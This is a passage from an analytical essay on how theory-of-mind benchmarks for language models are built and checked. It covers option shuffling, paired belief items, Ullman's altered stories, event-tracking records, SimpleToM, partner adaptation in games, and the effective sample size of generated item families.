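Hu and colleagues also kept the story but scrambled the order of its sentences or words. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. The researchers did not test people on this version, though they expected scrambled words to cause them trouble. The result suggests that models can rely largely on a story's vocabulary to choose an answer. Seeing "bird flu", "chicken" and "bought" in a jumble would probably be enough for a model to find the auntie's warning.

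Language models sometimes favour a particular letter, so test builders change the order of the options. Tong and colleagues ask each question five times, with four rotations and one random order, and average the results. The rotations put the correct answer in each position once, so a model that always answers A is right on exactly one of the four. Shuffling deals well with position, but it doesn't remove cues in the wording, such as a correct answer that is longer than the other options.

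A test builder can also put a known cue in the wrong options, so that a model relying on it will answer incorrectly. Each wrong option in Hu and colleagues' items represents a particular mistake, such as taking the remark literally or choosing an answer that shares words with the story. When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it mostly chose the literal option, so word overlap probably wasn't the main cause of its errors. A builder could apply the same method to CogToM by putting "hinted" in some of the wrong options and making them longer than the correct answer.

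### Rewording and reversing

Paraphrasing the story while keeping its facts shows whether a score depends on particular phrases. Each paraphrase needs to be checked to make sure the correct answer hasn't changed. Paraphrasing may also preserve the cue. For example, if a model rewrites each answer option at about its original length, the longest option will still be the longest.

ToMi's random templates stopped some shortcuts, and a later version called ParaphrasedToMi rewords its stories to remove others. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reprint results on it from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and co-authors:

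| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort (2024) | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

o3-mini did much worse than guessing when the character's belief was true, although its false-belief scores alone would suggest that it had mastered the task. A model that tends to name the old location, whether or not the character saw the object move, would produce this pattern. A model that has learned that such stories usually involve a mistake might also produce it.

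**Changes that reverse the answer.** A more demanding check alters one fact so that a different option becomes correct. In the auntie's item, if we replaced the bird flu outbreak with a basketball final, her question about the news would most likely be small talk, and the key would change from C to B. A model that picks the longest option, or the one with "hinted" in it, will still choose C. However, somebody has to confirm the new key, and a careless edit can leave both answers plausible.

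Every BigToM story has a true-belief and a false-belief version with opposite correct answers, and Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also answers the true-belief version correctly. Suppose a model fails to register that a coworker swapped Noor's oat milk for almond milk. It will say that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. If Noor missed the swap, that answer is right, but for the wrong reason. In the version where she sees the swap, the same answer is wrong. Pairing also lowers the success rate of guessing between two options from 50% to 25%.

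The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had these scores without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Question asks for | Initial belief stated? | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what the person saw | No | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| | Yes | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Action, from what the person saw | No | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| | Yes | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Belief, from what the person did | No | 86% | 53% | 40% |
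| | Yes | 62% | 77% | 40% |

The last row shows the value of pairing. A score of 77% on false belief looks respectable, but GPT-4 got both versions right in only 40% of the stories. We can also work out how often it got both wrong. If T and F are the two separate scores and B is the score for both, the share is

1 − T − F + B = 1 − 0.62 − 0.77 + 0.40 = 0.01

GPT-4 was right on exactly one version in about 59% of the stories. Both versions offer the same two beliefs, so in these stories GPT-4 gave the same answer to both, even though the person acted differently. The figure in the row above is also 59%. Some of these errors are excusable, because the backward questions are uncertain and people found them hard too, but a single average would have hidden the pattern.

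A model could still pass both versions by using a shortcut. In BigToM's questions that start from what the person saw, the two versions differ in one sentence, which says whether the person notices the event. A model could learn to choose the new state after "sees" and the old state after "does not notice". Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their items have similar sentence structures and suggest paraphrasing them. They report that one worked example raised GPT-4's paired score on action questions without a stated belief from 79% to 98%, and an example with its reasoning written out raised it to 100%. They caution that copying the reasoning in such an example is enough to solve most of the items.

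The table shows which checks would catch some typical cues.

| Cue | Options only | Shuffled options | Paraphrased story | Pair with reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is the longest option | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the options stay the same |
| The key is usually in position C | May miss it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the order stays the same |
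| The key is the first container mentioned | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it | Catches it |
| "Sees" goes with one answer and "does not notice" with the other | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it | Misses it |

### Small changes to famous stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), the best-known use of altered items, began as a reply to Kosinski. Ullman took stories that GPT-3.5 had solved and made small changes that kept the principles of theory of mind intact. In the story about the mislabelled bag, he made the bag transparent, made the character unable to read the label, had a trusted friend tell her what was inside, or had her fill the bag and write the label herself. In each version, she no longer has any reason to believe the label. He made similar changes to the story about a moved object.

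In early 2023, GPT-3.5 often kept giving the answer that fitted the original story. When the container was transparent, it put 95% of its probability on the contents named on the label. Ullman argues that we should be sceptical of theory of mind in models by default and give striking failures more weight than a good average. This seems right as a reply to the claim that a model has a general ability, because someone who understands beliefs should cope with a transparent container. But a failure needs explaining as much as a success, and we can't explain it from a single altered story.

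Shapira and co-authors tested the idea more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), using six tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the people around him. One of the study's datasets applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories. When the mislabelled containers were transparent, the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time, whereas guessing between the two contents would give 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were consistently following the label rather than answering at random.

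### Does a transparent bag test theory of mind?

A model could fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand beliefs, or because it doesn't realise that a person looking at a transparent bag will see what is in it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, separated these explanations by adding one missing step at a time to 14 stories. They asked about each version 20 times. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container labelled "jam" but full of ice cream and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating.

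| What the story says | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

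Explaining transparency made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. The version about recognising the label is a useful control because it is about as long and also mentions recognition, but leaves out the information needed to answer. GPT-4 scored only 27% on it, so neither the extra sentence nor the word "recognises" can explain most of the gain.

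Gandhi and colleagues had similarly objected that mistakes about transparent objects are mistakes about perception, not about what people infer from what they see. They found that adding a sentence saying the person can see through the object reduced these errors in the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Pi and colleagues found no improvement from adding that anyone can see inside. The results may differ because the first sentence is about a particular person and the second is about people in general, or because the studies used different versions of GPT-4.

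The reply is a good argument against the view that these models were only matching familiar stories, because GPT-4 did far better even though the added sentences made the items no more like Kosinski's originals. It is less convincing as a defence of the models' theory of mind. Once the story says that Anna recognises the ice cream, the model has little left to infer about her belief and mainly has to ignore the label. Pi and colleagues themselves say that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They also point out that people did relatively badly on the transparent version in Strachan and colleagues' study, so the change may be less trivial than it looks.

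Test builders should include both versions of the story, one that states what Anna recognises and one that doesn't. A model that passes only the first has trouble inferring what Anna knows from what she sees. A model that fails both may have trouble reasoning about her belief, or it may be following the label.

### Ten kinds of change

Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to ten classes of change. Five came from Ullman. The new ones were:

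- something changes by itself, as when green mangos ripen and turn red
- the story contains irrelevant facts
- the character draws a conclusion from past experience
- the character hears the truth from someone they don't trust
- a character's feelings reveal the information indirectly

They started with seven stories and wrote altered versions by hand wherever a change made sense, for a total of 68 tasks including the originals. Each task had 16 prompts modeled on Kosinski's revised test, including some about the real state of the world, which makes 1,088 questions.

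| Model | All questions | Unaltered stories | Automatic change | Tasks with all 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat (2023) | 73.7% | 73.2% | 53.8% | 3 of 68 |
| Yi-34B-Chat (2023) | 72.9% | 75.9% | 46.3% | 3 of 68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (2023) | 68.5% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 1 of 68 |
| Vicuna-33B (2023) | 58.0% | 67.0% | 38.8% | 0 of 68 |

The low scores for complete tasks are weak evidence about the effect of the alterations, because the models almost never completed an unaltered task either. The criterion is also strict. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of a task's 16 questions correctly would complete only 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of the tasks. The scores for single questions are more informative. Automatic change caused a large drop in all four models' scores. Putting an object on a container instead of in it lowered Mixtral's score from 75% to 50%, but Llama's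 only from 73% to 68%.

The drop for automatic change is hard to interpret. To follow the mango story, a model has to know that the fruit will turn red, remember whether Charlie knows this, and work out what he will expect to find. The first step tests knowledge of fruit rather than social reasoning. Nickel and colleagues' questions about the real state of the world can help distinguish the two if the results are reported separately from those for the belief questions. Otherwise, the drop is as ambiguous as the transparent bag result.

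### How newer models handle the changes

Models from 2025 handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each kind of change, since newer models may have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5 (August 2025), DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), Grok-3-mini (2025) and a version of Claude available by January 2026. Partly correct answers got half credit. All four models got full marks or close to it on most of the changes to the mislabelled box, and full marks when an absent character learned by phone that an object was going to move.

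Claude did better with its reasoning mode on. On the transparent box, it scored 100% with reasoning and 50% without. In the story where Jake packs toys into a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself, Claude without reasoning first answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Their experiment used only one story per change, so its evidence for this is only suggestive.

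Nearly all the models failed two altered stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain sight both times, so the expected answer is that Adu will look in the new place. GPT-5 got half marks for the aquarium story, and every other score on the two stories was zero. In its reasoning summary, Claude classified the suitcase story as a classic false-belief task, and it answered that Adu would look on the chest.

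That looks like the effect of a surface cue, but the answer key is also open to dispute. In the story, Adu comes into the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away, but there is no mention of him looking around. A reader could take the question to be about what Adu thinks as he walks in, which would make the chest the right answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene, but an ambiguous question would also explain the zeros. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around the room before he does anything else would remove most of the ambiguity. If a model still answered "the chest", the story's familiar structure would be a much more likely explanation.

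## Does a right answer require reasoning about minds?

An item can be free of surface cues and still demand little reasoning about minds. In BigToM, for example, Noor the barista didn't notice a coworker swapping the oat milk in her pitcher for almond milk. To predict that she will use the pitcher for an oat-milk cappuccino, a reader takes three steps:

1. Record the events. Oat milk went into the pitcher, almond milk replaced it, and Noor was busy at the time.
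2. Infer a mental state. Noor still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.
3. Apply the mental state. Someone who wants oat milk and believes it is in the pitcher will use the pitcher.

Following parcels around a warehouse would require the same kind of record, so only the inference and its application are specifically about minds. Items differ greatly in how much of each they require. The record is hard to keep in StorySim's main stories, which contain 100 movements between places, but it is easy to remember what happened before the auntie asked Chen Wei about the news.

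A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, so researchers have done one of the steps for the model and measured how much its answers improved.

### A program that keeps the record

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a system called PDDL-MIND to do the record-keeping that GPT-4o (2024) would otherwise have done. The system uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for describing actions to planning programs. The researchers wrote a rule for each of a few actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. Each rule specifies what must be true before the action can happen and what changes afterwards. For example, Karen can open a microwave only if she is in the same place as it. Afterwards, the microwave is open and Karen has seen everything inside it.

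GPT-4o translates the setting into this notation, then turns the story into a list of actions. A program carries out the actions in order, skipping any that the rules don't allow, and records the situation after each one. GPT-4o then answers the question from these records.

Yi and colleagues tried this on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA contains the household searches that Jin and colleagues generated with a planner. MuMa-ToM has 900 examples in which several people act and talk. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, with questions about who knows a piece of information and who could answer a question about it.

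| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the story and reasons step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o also gets its own list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o gets the program's full record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The first FANToM figure covers three types of question, but the next two figures cover only two types. With the full record, the figure for all three types was 78.5%.

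With the record, GPT-4o outscored people on MMToM-QA and came within five points of them on MuMa-ToM. More than half of the improvement on both benchmarks came from the list of actions alone. Turning the prose into a list therefore helped GPT-4o more than having a program work out the consequences.

Yi and colleagues then inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full record, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. In 13 cases, the record was wrong or incomplete. For example, GPT-4o had classified a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program couldn't let David open it and the record stopped after his first step.

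In the other 27 cases, the record was right but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. In one, Karen opens a microwave containing a bag of chips and then closes it. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a remote control. GPT-4o noted that leaving the chips suggested she wanted something else, but it chose the chips because nothing she did pointed to a remote control.

GPT-4o was wrong on about 12% of the questions, and Yi and colleagues estimate that a perfect record would still leave about 8% wrong. The estimate is rough because it is based on a sample of 40, so the true share of errors that are failures of reasoning could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

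They conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly because they read and track events unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. They suggest that other test builders run the same check. If a record of events is nearly enough to solve a benchmark, the benchmark mostly tests record-keeping, and the items that models still get wrong are better candidates for testing social reasoning.

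### What the record gives away

The record contains physical facts and, after each action, a list of everything the person has seen and heard so far. Under the researchers' rules, people see whatever is inside a container they open and hear whatever is said while they are present. These rules are a small theory of how people come to know things.

This matters most for questions about goals. On MMToM-QA, the record raised GPT-4o's accuracy on goal questions from 43.5% to 85.7%, but on belief questions only from 85.3% to 91.0%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so without the record GPT-4o was probably making some consistent mistake on goal questions, such as choosing an object that the person had already seen. To work out that Karen doesn't want the chips, you have to realise that she saw them and left them there, and the record states that she saw them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025)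 also improved mainly on goal questions, from 51.5% to 89.0%, and barely changed on belief questions.

FANToM's questions ask who knows something that came up in the conversation, so the list of what each person has heard nearly gives the answer. GPT-4o still scored only 72.9% and 76.6% on the two types of question that ask this. The error inspection didn't include FANToM, so it is unclear whether the lists were wrong or GPT-4o misused them.

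The dispute over Ullman's transparent bag was also about whether working out what someone perceives counts as theory of mind. The PDDL-MIND results show that GPT-4o reasons fairly well once it is given what each person has seen and heard, but they don't settle whether working this out is theory of mind. Yi and colleagues themselves caution that the gains may reflect a good fit with their rules rather than a better theory of mind.

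Comparing accuracy on two versions of the record would help settle whether a right answer requires reasoning about minds. One version would contain only physical facts, such as where the people and objects are, and the other would add the lists of what each person saw and heard. The difference in accuracy would show how much the lists help. The published comparison can't show this, because the full record adds the lists and the updated physical facts at the same time.

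The conclusion probably doesn't hold for hinting anyway, or for most of CogToM's action prediction. The rules have no action for a glance or a shake of the head. Somebody could add one, but they would have to decide what Xiaolan's shake of the head means before they could write down how it changes what Zhiwei believes. In the auntie's case, the record would include that Chen Wei heard her question, but the difficult part, working out what she meant by it, would remain. Event tracking is a serious worry for belief items and for goals that people reveal by searching, but a much smaller one for a remark in a four-sentence scene.

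### Questions about events and questions about beliefs

Another approach is to ask a model about the events and the beliefs in the same stories. The two main attempts reached opposite results.

ExploreToM's generator can tell whether the answer to a question depends on whom it is about. If everyone in the story would give the same answer, Sclar and colleagues count the question as one that requires only event tracking. Models found these questions harder than those on which people's beliefs differ:

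| Model | Everyone would agree | Beliefs differ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (December 2024) | 37% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) | 31% | 49% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (2023) | 26% | 45% |

Sclar and colleagues take this as evidence that models lack robust event tracking. But they had searched for stories that the models got wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard such questions usually are. Many of the supposed tracking questions also ask about beliefs, for example where Charles thinks Anne is. A model biased toward answers in which someone is mistaken, as o3-mini seemed to be on ParaphrasedToMi, will do badly when nobody is. Low scores on ExploreToM's shared-belief questions could therefore come from this bias rather than from a failure to track the apple.

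Another of their experiments suggests that models lack more than event tracking. They trained five versions of a model on ExploreToM stories, varying the share of stories with at least one question that required theory of mind. The model needed a high share to do well on ToMi. If it had lacked only event tracking, stories that required only event tracking should have helped about as much. The experiment isn't conclusive, though, because a model trained only on stories in which everyone agrees can learn to report where things really are, which is the wrong answer when a question asks about a false belief.

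Getachew and Saparov matched the two kinds of question more closely. In their StorySim stories, Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, and Bob and Charlie see where Alice goes next. Charlie later meets Alice elsewhere without Bob. The belief question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The event question is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer. A third version replaces the people with objects that somebody moves.

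Every model tested, including GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.4 (2026) and the Qwen 3.5 family (2026), did far worse on the belief question than on the event question. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4 by only nine points on beliefs, despite being released years later. The GPT and Qwen models did almost equally well on event questions about people and event questions about objects.

The event question is easier partly because it specifies which moment to look for. To answer the belief question, a model has to work out that the relevant moment is the three-way meeting. That requires understanding what Bob knows about Charlie's knowledge, so the extra difficulty may well be social. It could also come simply from the question needing one more step. A control question about nested records, such as what one logbook lists as the contents of another, would help to separate the two explanations.

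Getachew and Saparov describe event tracking as an upper limit on theory of mind, but GPT-5.4's answers don't quite fit that description. The model got the event question wrong in 19 of the 100 stories but answered the belief question correctly in ten of them. Guessing among the six possible places would have produced about three correct answers. A model can evidently find the right belief even when it can't answer the matching question about events, at least as Getachew and Saparov worded it.

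A separate experiment added characters to the stories while keeping their length constant. GPT-4 became much better at the event question but hardly changed on the matching first-order belief question, so poor event tracking probably wasn't what limited its performance on beliefs.

Some wrong answers have little to do with reasoning about minds. In one set of these experiments, GPT-4's most common failure was to reply that it didn't have enough information. DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) most often failed by running out of space while reconstructing the story, because it repeatedly started again when it could not account for a movement.

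### Knowing what Mary knows

The stories in SimpleToM are so short that a model has almost nothing to keep track of. In one, Mary takes a can of mouldy Pringles to the cashier. Gu and colleagues ask three questions about each story, in this case whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to supply the fact that people can't see inside a Pringles can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked devices and misbehaviour that nobody witnessed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

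| Model | Awareness | Next action | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models nearly always answered that Mary did not know about the mould, but often predicted that she would report it. People answered the three types of question much more consistently. Gu and colleagues describe the first type as testing explicit theory of mind and the other two as testing applied theory of mind.

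In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would care most about safety. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

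The researchers then tried several kinds of help with GPT-4o:

| Help | Next action | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| A reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| The reminder and that instruction together | 93.5% | 94.7% |

The reminder gave GPT-4o no new facts, because it only repeated what GPT-4o had already said. Once reminded of Mary's ignorance, GPT-4o could usually use it to predict her behaviour. Its main problem was not realising that her ignorance mattered. Wagner and colleagues had complained that false-belief tests leave out this step, which an action prediction item does test if it never mentions beliefs or awareness.

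The comparison has a weakness, however, because everyone in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so the right answer to the first question is always no. A model that always denied awareness would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B (2024) got 91.8% on this question and the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 62.1%, which looks more like a difference in the tendency to say no than a difference in understanding. Gu and colleagues chose only false beliefs because, when a belief is true, a model can answer correctly by reporting the facts. That is a problem for a true-belief story used alone, but not for one paired with a false-belief story, because a model would have to distinguish the two to get both right. In a true-belief version of Mary's story, the can would be transparent and the mould plainly visible, so Mary would presumably notice it and put the can back.

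The low scores for next actions are harder to dismiss, because a model that consistently overlooks Mary's ignorance is making a real mistake. But models may pick the wrong option partly because "report the moldy chips" repeats the most striking words in the story.

### Can models recover the missing step?

A model might fail to apply what it knows because it lacks the necessary reasoning ability, or because it has the ability but doesn't use it without help. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tries to distinguish these explanations using three fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) scored 51.5% overall on SimpleToM, but this average hid a gap between question types. The model got 99.4% of the awareness questions right and only 28.9% of the questions about the next action.

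A reminder about awareness raised the model's accuracy on next actions to 63.2%. The researchers also briefly trained the model before each question, adjusting a small set of added weights using a related question and its answer, then resetting them before the next question. Accuracy was 37.1% with training alone and 69.7% with training and the reminder, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

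Putting an answered example in the prompt, without any training, gave 66.0% accuracy. But the same method reduced Llama's accuracy in judging whether the action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to take people's ignorance into account in general, it should have helped with both questions.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what these models can do, but they leave open whether the models also lack some of the reasoning. Gains from showing models answered examples need especially careful interpretation, because the correct answers in SimpleToM are always of the same kind. GPT-oss-20B (2025) scored 73.4% on predicting next actions after seeing examples from other kinds of situation, but the researchers note that this could reflect better reasoning or learning which answers are usually right.

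The gap between explicit and applied questions also depends on the benchmark. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 points across the three models. On OpenToM, which has longer stories, the largest gap was 8.5 points. On DynToM, where mental states change over several scenes, Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The OpenToM and DynToM comparisons are looser because their explicit and applied questions differ in more than the step they test.

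DynToM also provides a counterpart to PDDL-MIND. Saxena and colleagues gave three models tables of the characters' annotated mental states, so the models no longer had to infer them. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. On this test, knowing the mental states was far from enough to answer correctly. All three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

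### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In Mary's story, the model has to predict what somebody else will do. A model that works with people must also decide what to do itself. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind (prediction), not functional theory of mind (adapting to a partner). Testers assume that a person who can predict a partner will also act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think nobody should assume this of a language model.

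Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure adaptation by regret, the average number of points per round by which a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the best player's reward in round *t* and rₜ is the model's. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and gets 1 point every time. A model that plays all three moves equally often averages 0, so its regret is 1.

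| Player | Predicted the partner's move | Regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 and Mixtral could nearly always predict the opponent's next move, but they played as if they couldn't. Game theorists would recommend playing the three moves evenly against an unknown opponent because it is the safest policy, but there is little reason to play safe after the opponent has repeated the same move dozens of times.

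Riemer and colleagues also gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct (2024) the partner's actual next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.238, well above that of the learning program. When they told it to maximise its reward and removed the table of payoffs from the prompt, regret fell to 0.103. They suspect that the model had difficulty reasoning over a long prompt. If so, its failure to adapt was not specific to social reasoning either.

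The DeepSeek model showed the reverse pattern, playing almost perfectly although following its own predictions would have produced poor results. But its success was narrow, since its regret in the same game was 0.906 against a partner that reacted to earlier moves.

A partner that always plays rock hardly has a mind to reason about, and the learning program predicts its moves by counting them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models understood their partners. It does show that a model can predict a partner's moves well without acting well, and vice versa, so a good score on action prediction is weak evidence about how a model would treat somebody.

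Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when a model only advises people who make their own decisions. They also expect that training on these games would soon fix the problem, but they argue that companies don't usually retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation alone.

### Does the method matter if the answers are right?

Riemer and colleagues defend roughly the view that if a model always predicted people correctly and responded well to them, it would be pointless to ask whether it was really reasoning about their minds. They argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it. A model could predict people just as well from something that always accompanies a belief as from the belief itself. They add that reinforcement learning systems without an explicit model of their surroundings can in principle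 produce all the same behaviour as systems with one.

That argument works when the substitute always accompanies the belief. On a test, it may do so only because the items resemble each other. For example, the label on a bag always matches what Sam believes is inside until a test includes a transparent bag. Judging by performance is reasonable, but the test must then include situations in which the shortcut and the belief lead to different answers, like the one Phillips and colleagues used with their control group of infants. Evidence about how a model reaches its answers can help test builders choose which situations to test, even if they don't care about the method for its own sake.

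Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that machines need to explain why people behave as they do, as well as predict their behaviour. A system that only extrapolates people's movements can't provide such explanations. He also expects that understanding people's reasons would help in rare situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide, but he says how this would work is still an open question.

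The distinction between predicting and explaining is less sharp for intention and hinting items, because the answer is itself an explanation, as when a model says what the auntie meant by her remark. An item could also test whether the model uses that explanation by putting the model in Chen Wei's place and asking what it would do at the checkout. To show that it had taken the hint, the model would have to say it would leave the chicken behind or at least ask the auntie about the outbreak.

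## How much does a large item family add to a small one?

GPT-5.1 wrote the 99 questions in CogToM's hinting family, following the pattern of the five to ten groups that people had written first. A model that gets one kind of hint wrong will probably get most of the similar items wrong too, so the 99 answers provide less evidence than answers to 99 independent questions would. Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. They learn less about a country by interviewing ten people in each of ten villages than by interviewing one person in each of a hundred villages, because neighbours tend to be alike.

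### Counting independent items

Suppose a family has *n* items, *m* from each seed, and a model scores 1 or 0 on each item. Let σ² be the variance of the score on a single item, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model that gets a proportion *p* right. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores on two items from the same seed, and assume that items from different seeds are uncorrelated. Each item then has *m* − 1 siblings, and the variance of the average score is

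(1/n²) [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If all the items were independent, the variance would be just σ²/n. The part in square brackets on the right, known as the design effect, is the price of using siblings. Dividing *n* by it gives the number of independent items that would measure the model equally precisely, which is the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 100 items, 10 from each of 10 seeds, and the correlation between scores on items from the same seed (ρ) is 0.3, an illustrative value, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error rises from 4.0 points to 7.7, and the 95% interval widens from 72–88% to 65–95%.

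A ρ of 0.3 is not extreme. A model would produce it by getting about 94% of the items right for seven of the seeds and 47% for the other three. The table shows the effective number of items for other invented cases.

| ρ | 100 items, 10 seeds | 1,000 items, 10 seeds | 100 items, 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 92 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 33 | 77 |
| 0.74 | 13 | 13 | 57 |
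| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If ten seeds have produced 100 items and ρ is 0.3, generating another 900 items from the same seeds adds the equivalent of about six independent items. Writing 40 more seeds and keeping the total at 100 items adds about 50. As a generator produces more items from *k* seeds, the effective number approaches a ceiling of *k*/ρ.

The larger standard error is right for a claim about hints in general, since people could have written many other seeds. It would be too large for a claim about these ten patterns alone, but few benchmark users want to know only about those. The formula also treats the seeds as a random sample. If all ten hints are requests, the standard error doesn't account for the missing warnings and complaints.

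### How alike are siblings in practice?

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct (2024) to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many versions of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat all the problems as independent, contained the model's score on the whole pool in 99% of the draws with 100 templates and only 51% of the draws with ten.

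The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74. With this value, the simple formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of about 3.5. The formula predicted too little growth because the sets of 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. Qiu's more detailed formula, which accounts for this, was accurate to within a few percent.

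Items in the same family can also be much less alike. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu estimated a ρ of about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository, much of it because some repositories have harder tasks than others. CogToM's scenes probably fall in between, since they differ more than versions of one mathematics problem but follow a pattern more closely than bugs in one program do. Its spatial task may be closer to the mathematics, because a script made all 300 questions from five templates by swapping nouns. At a ρ of 0.74, those 300 questions would count as about seven independent ones.

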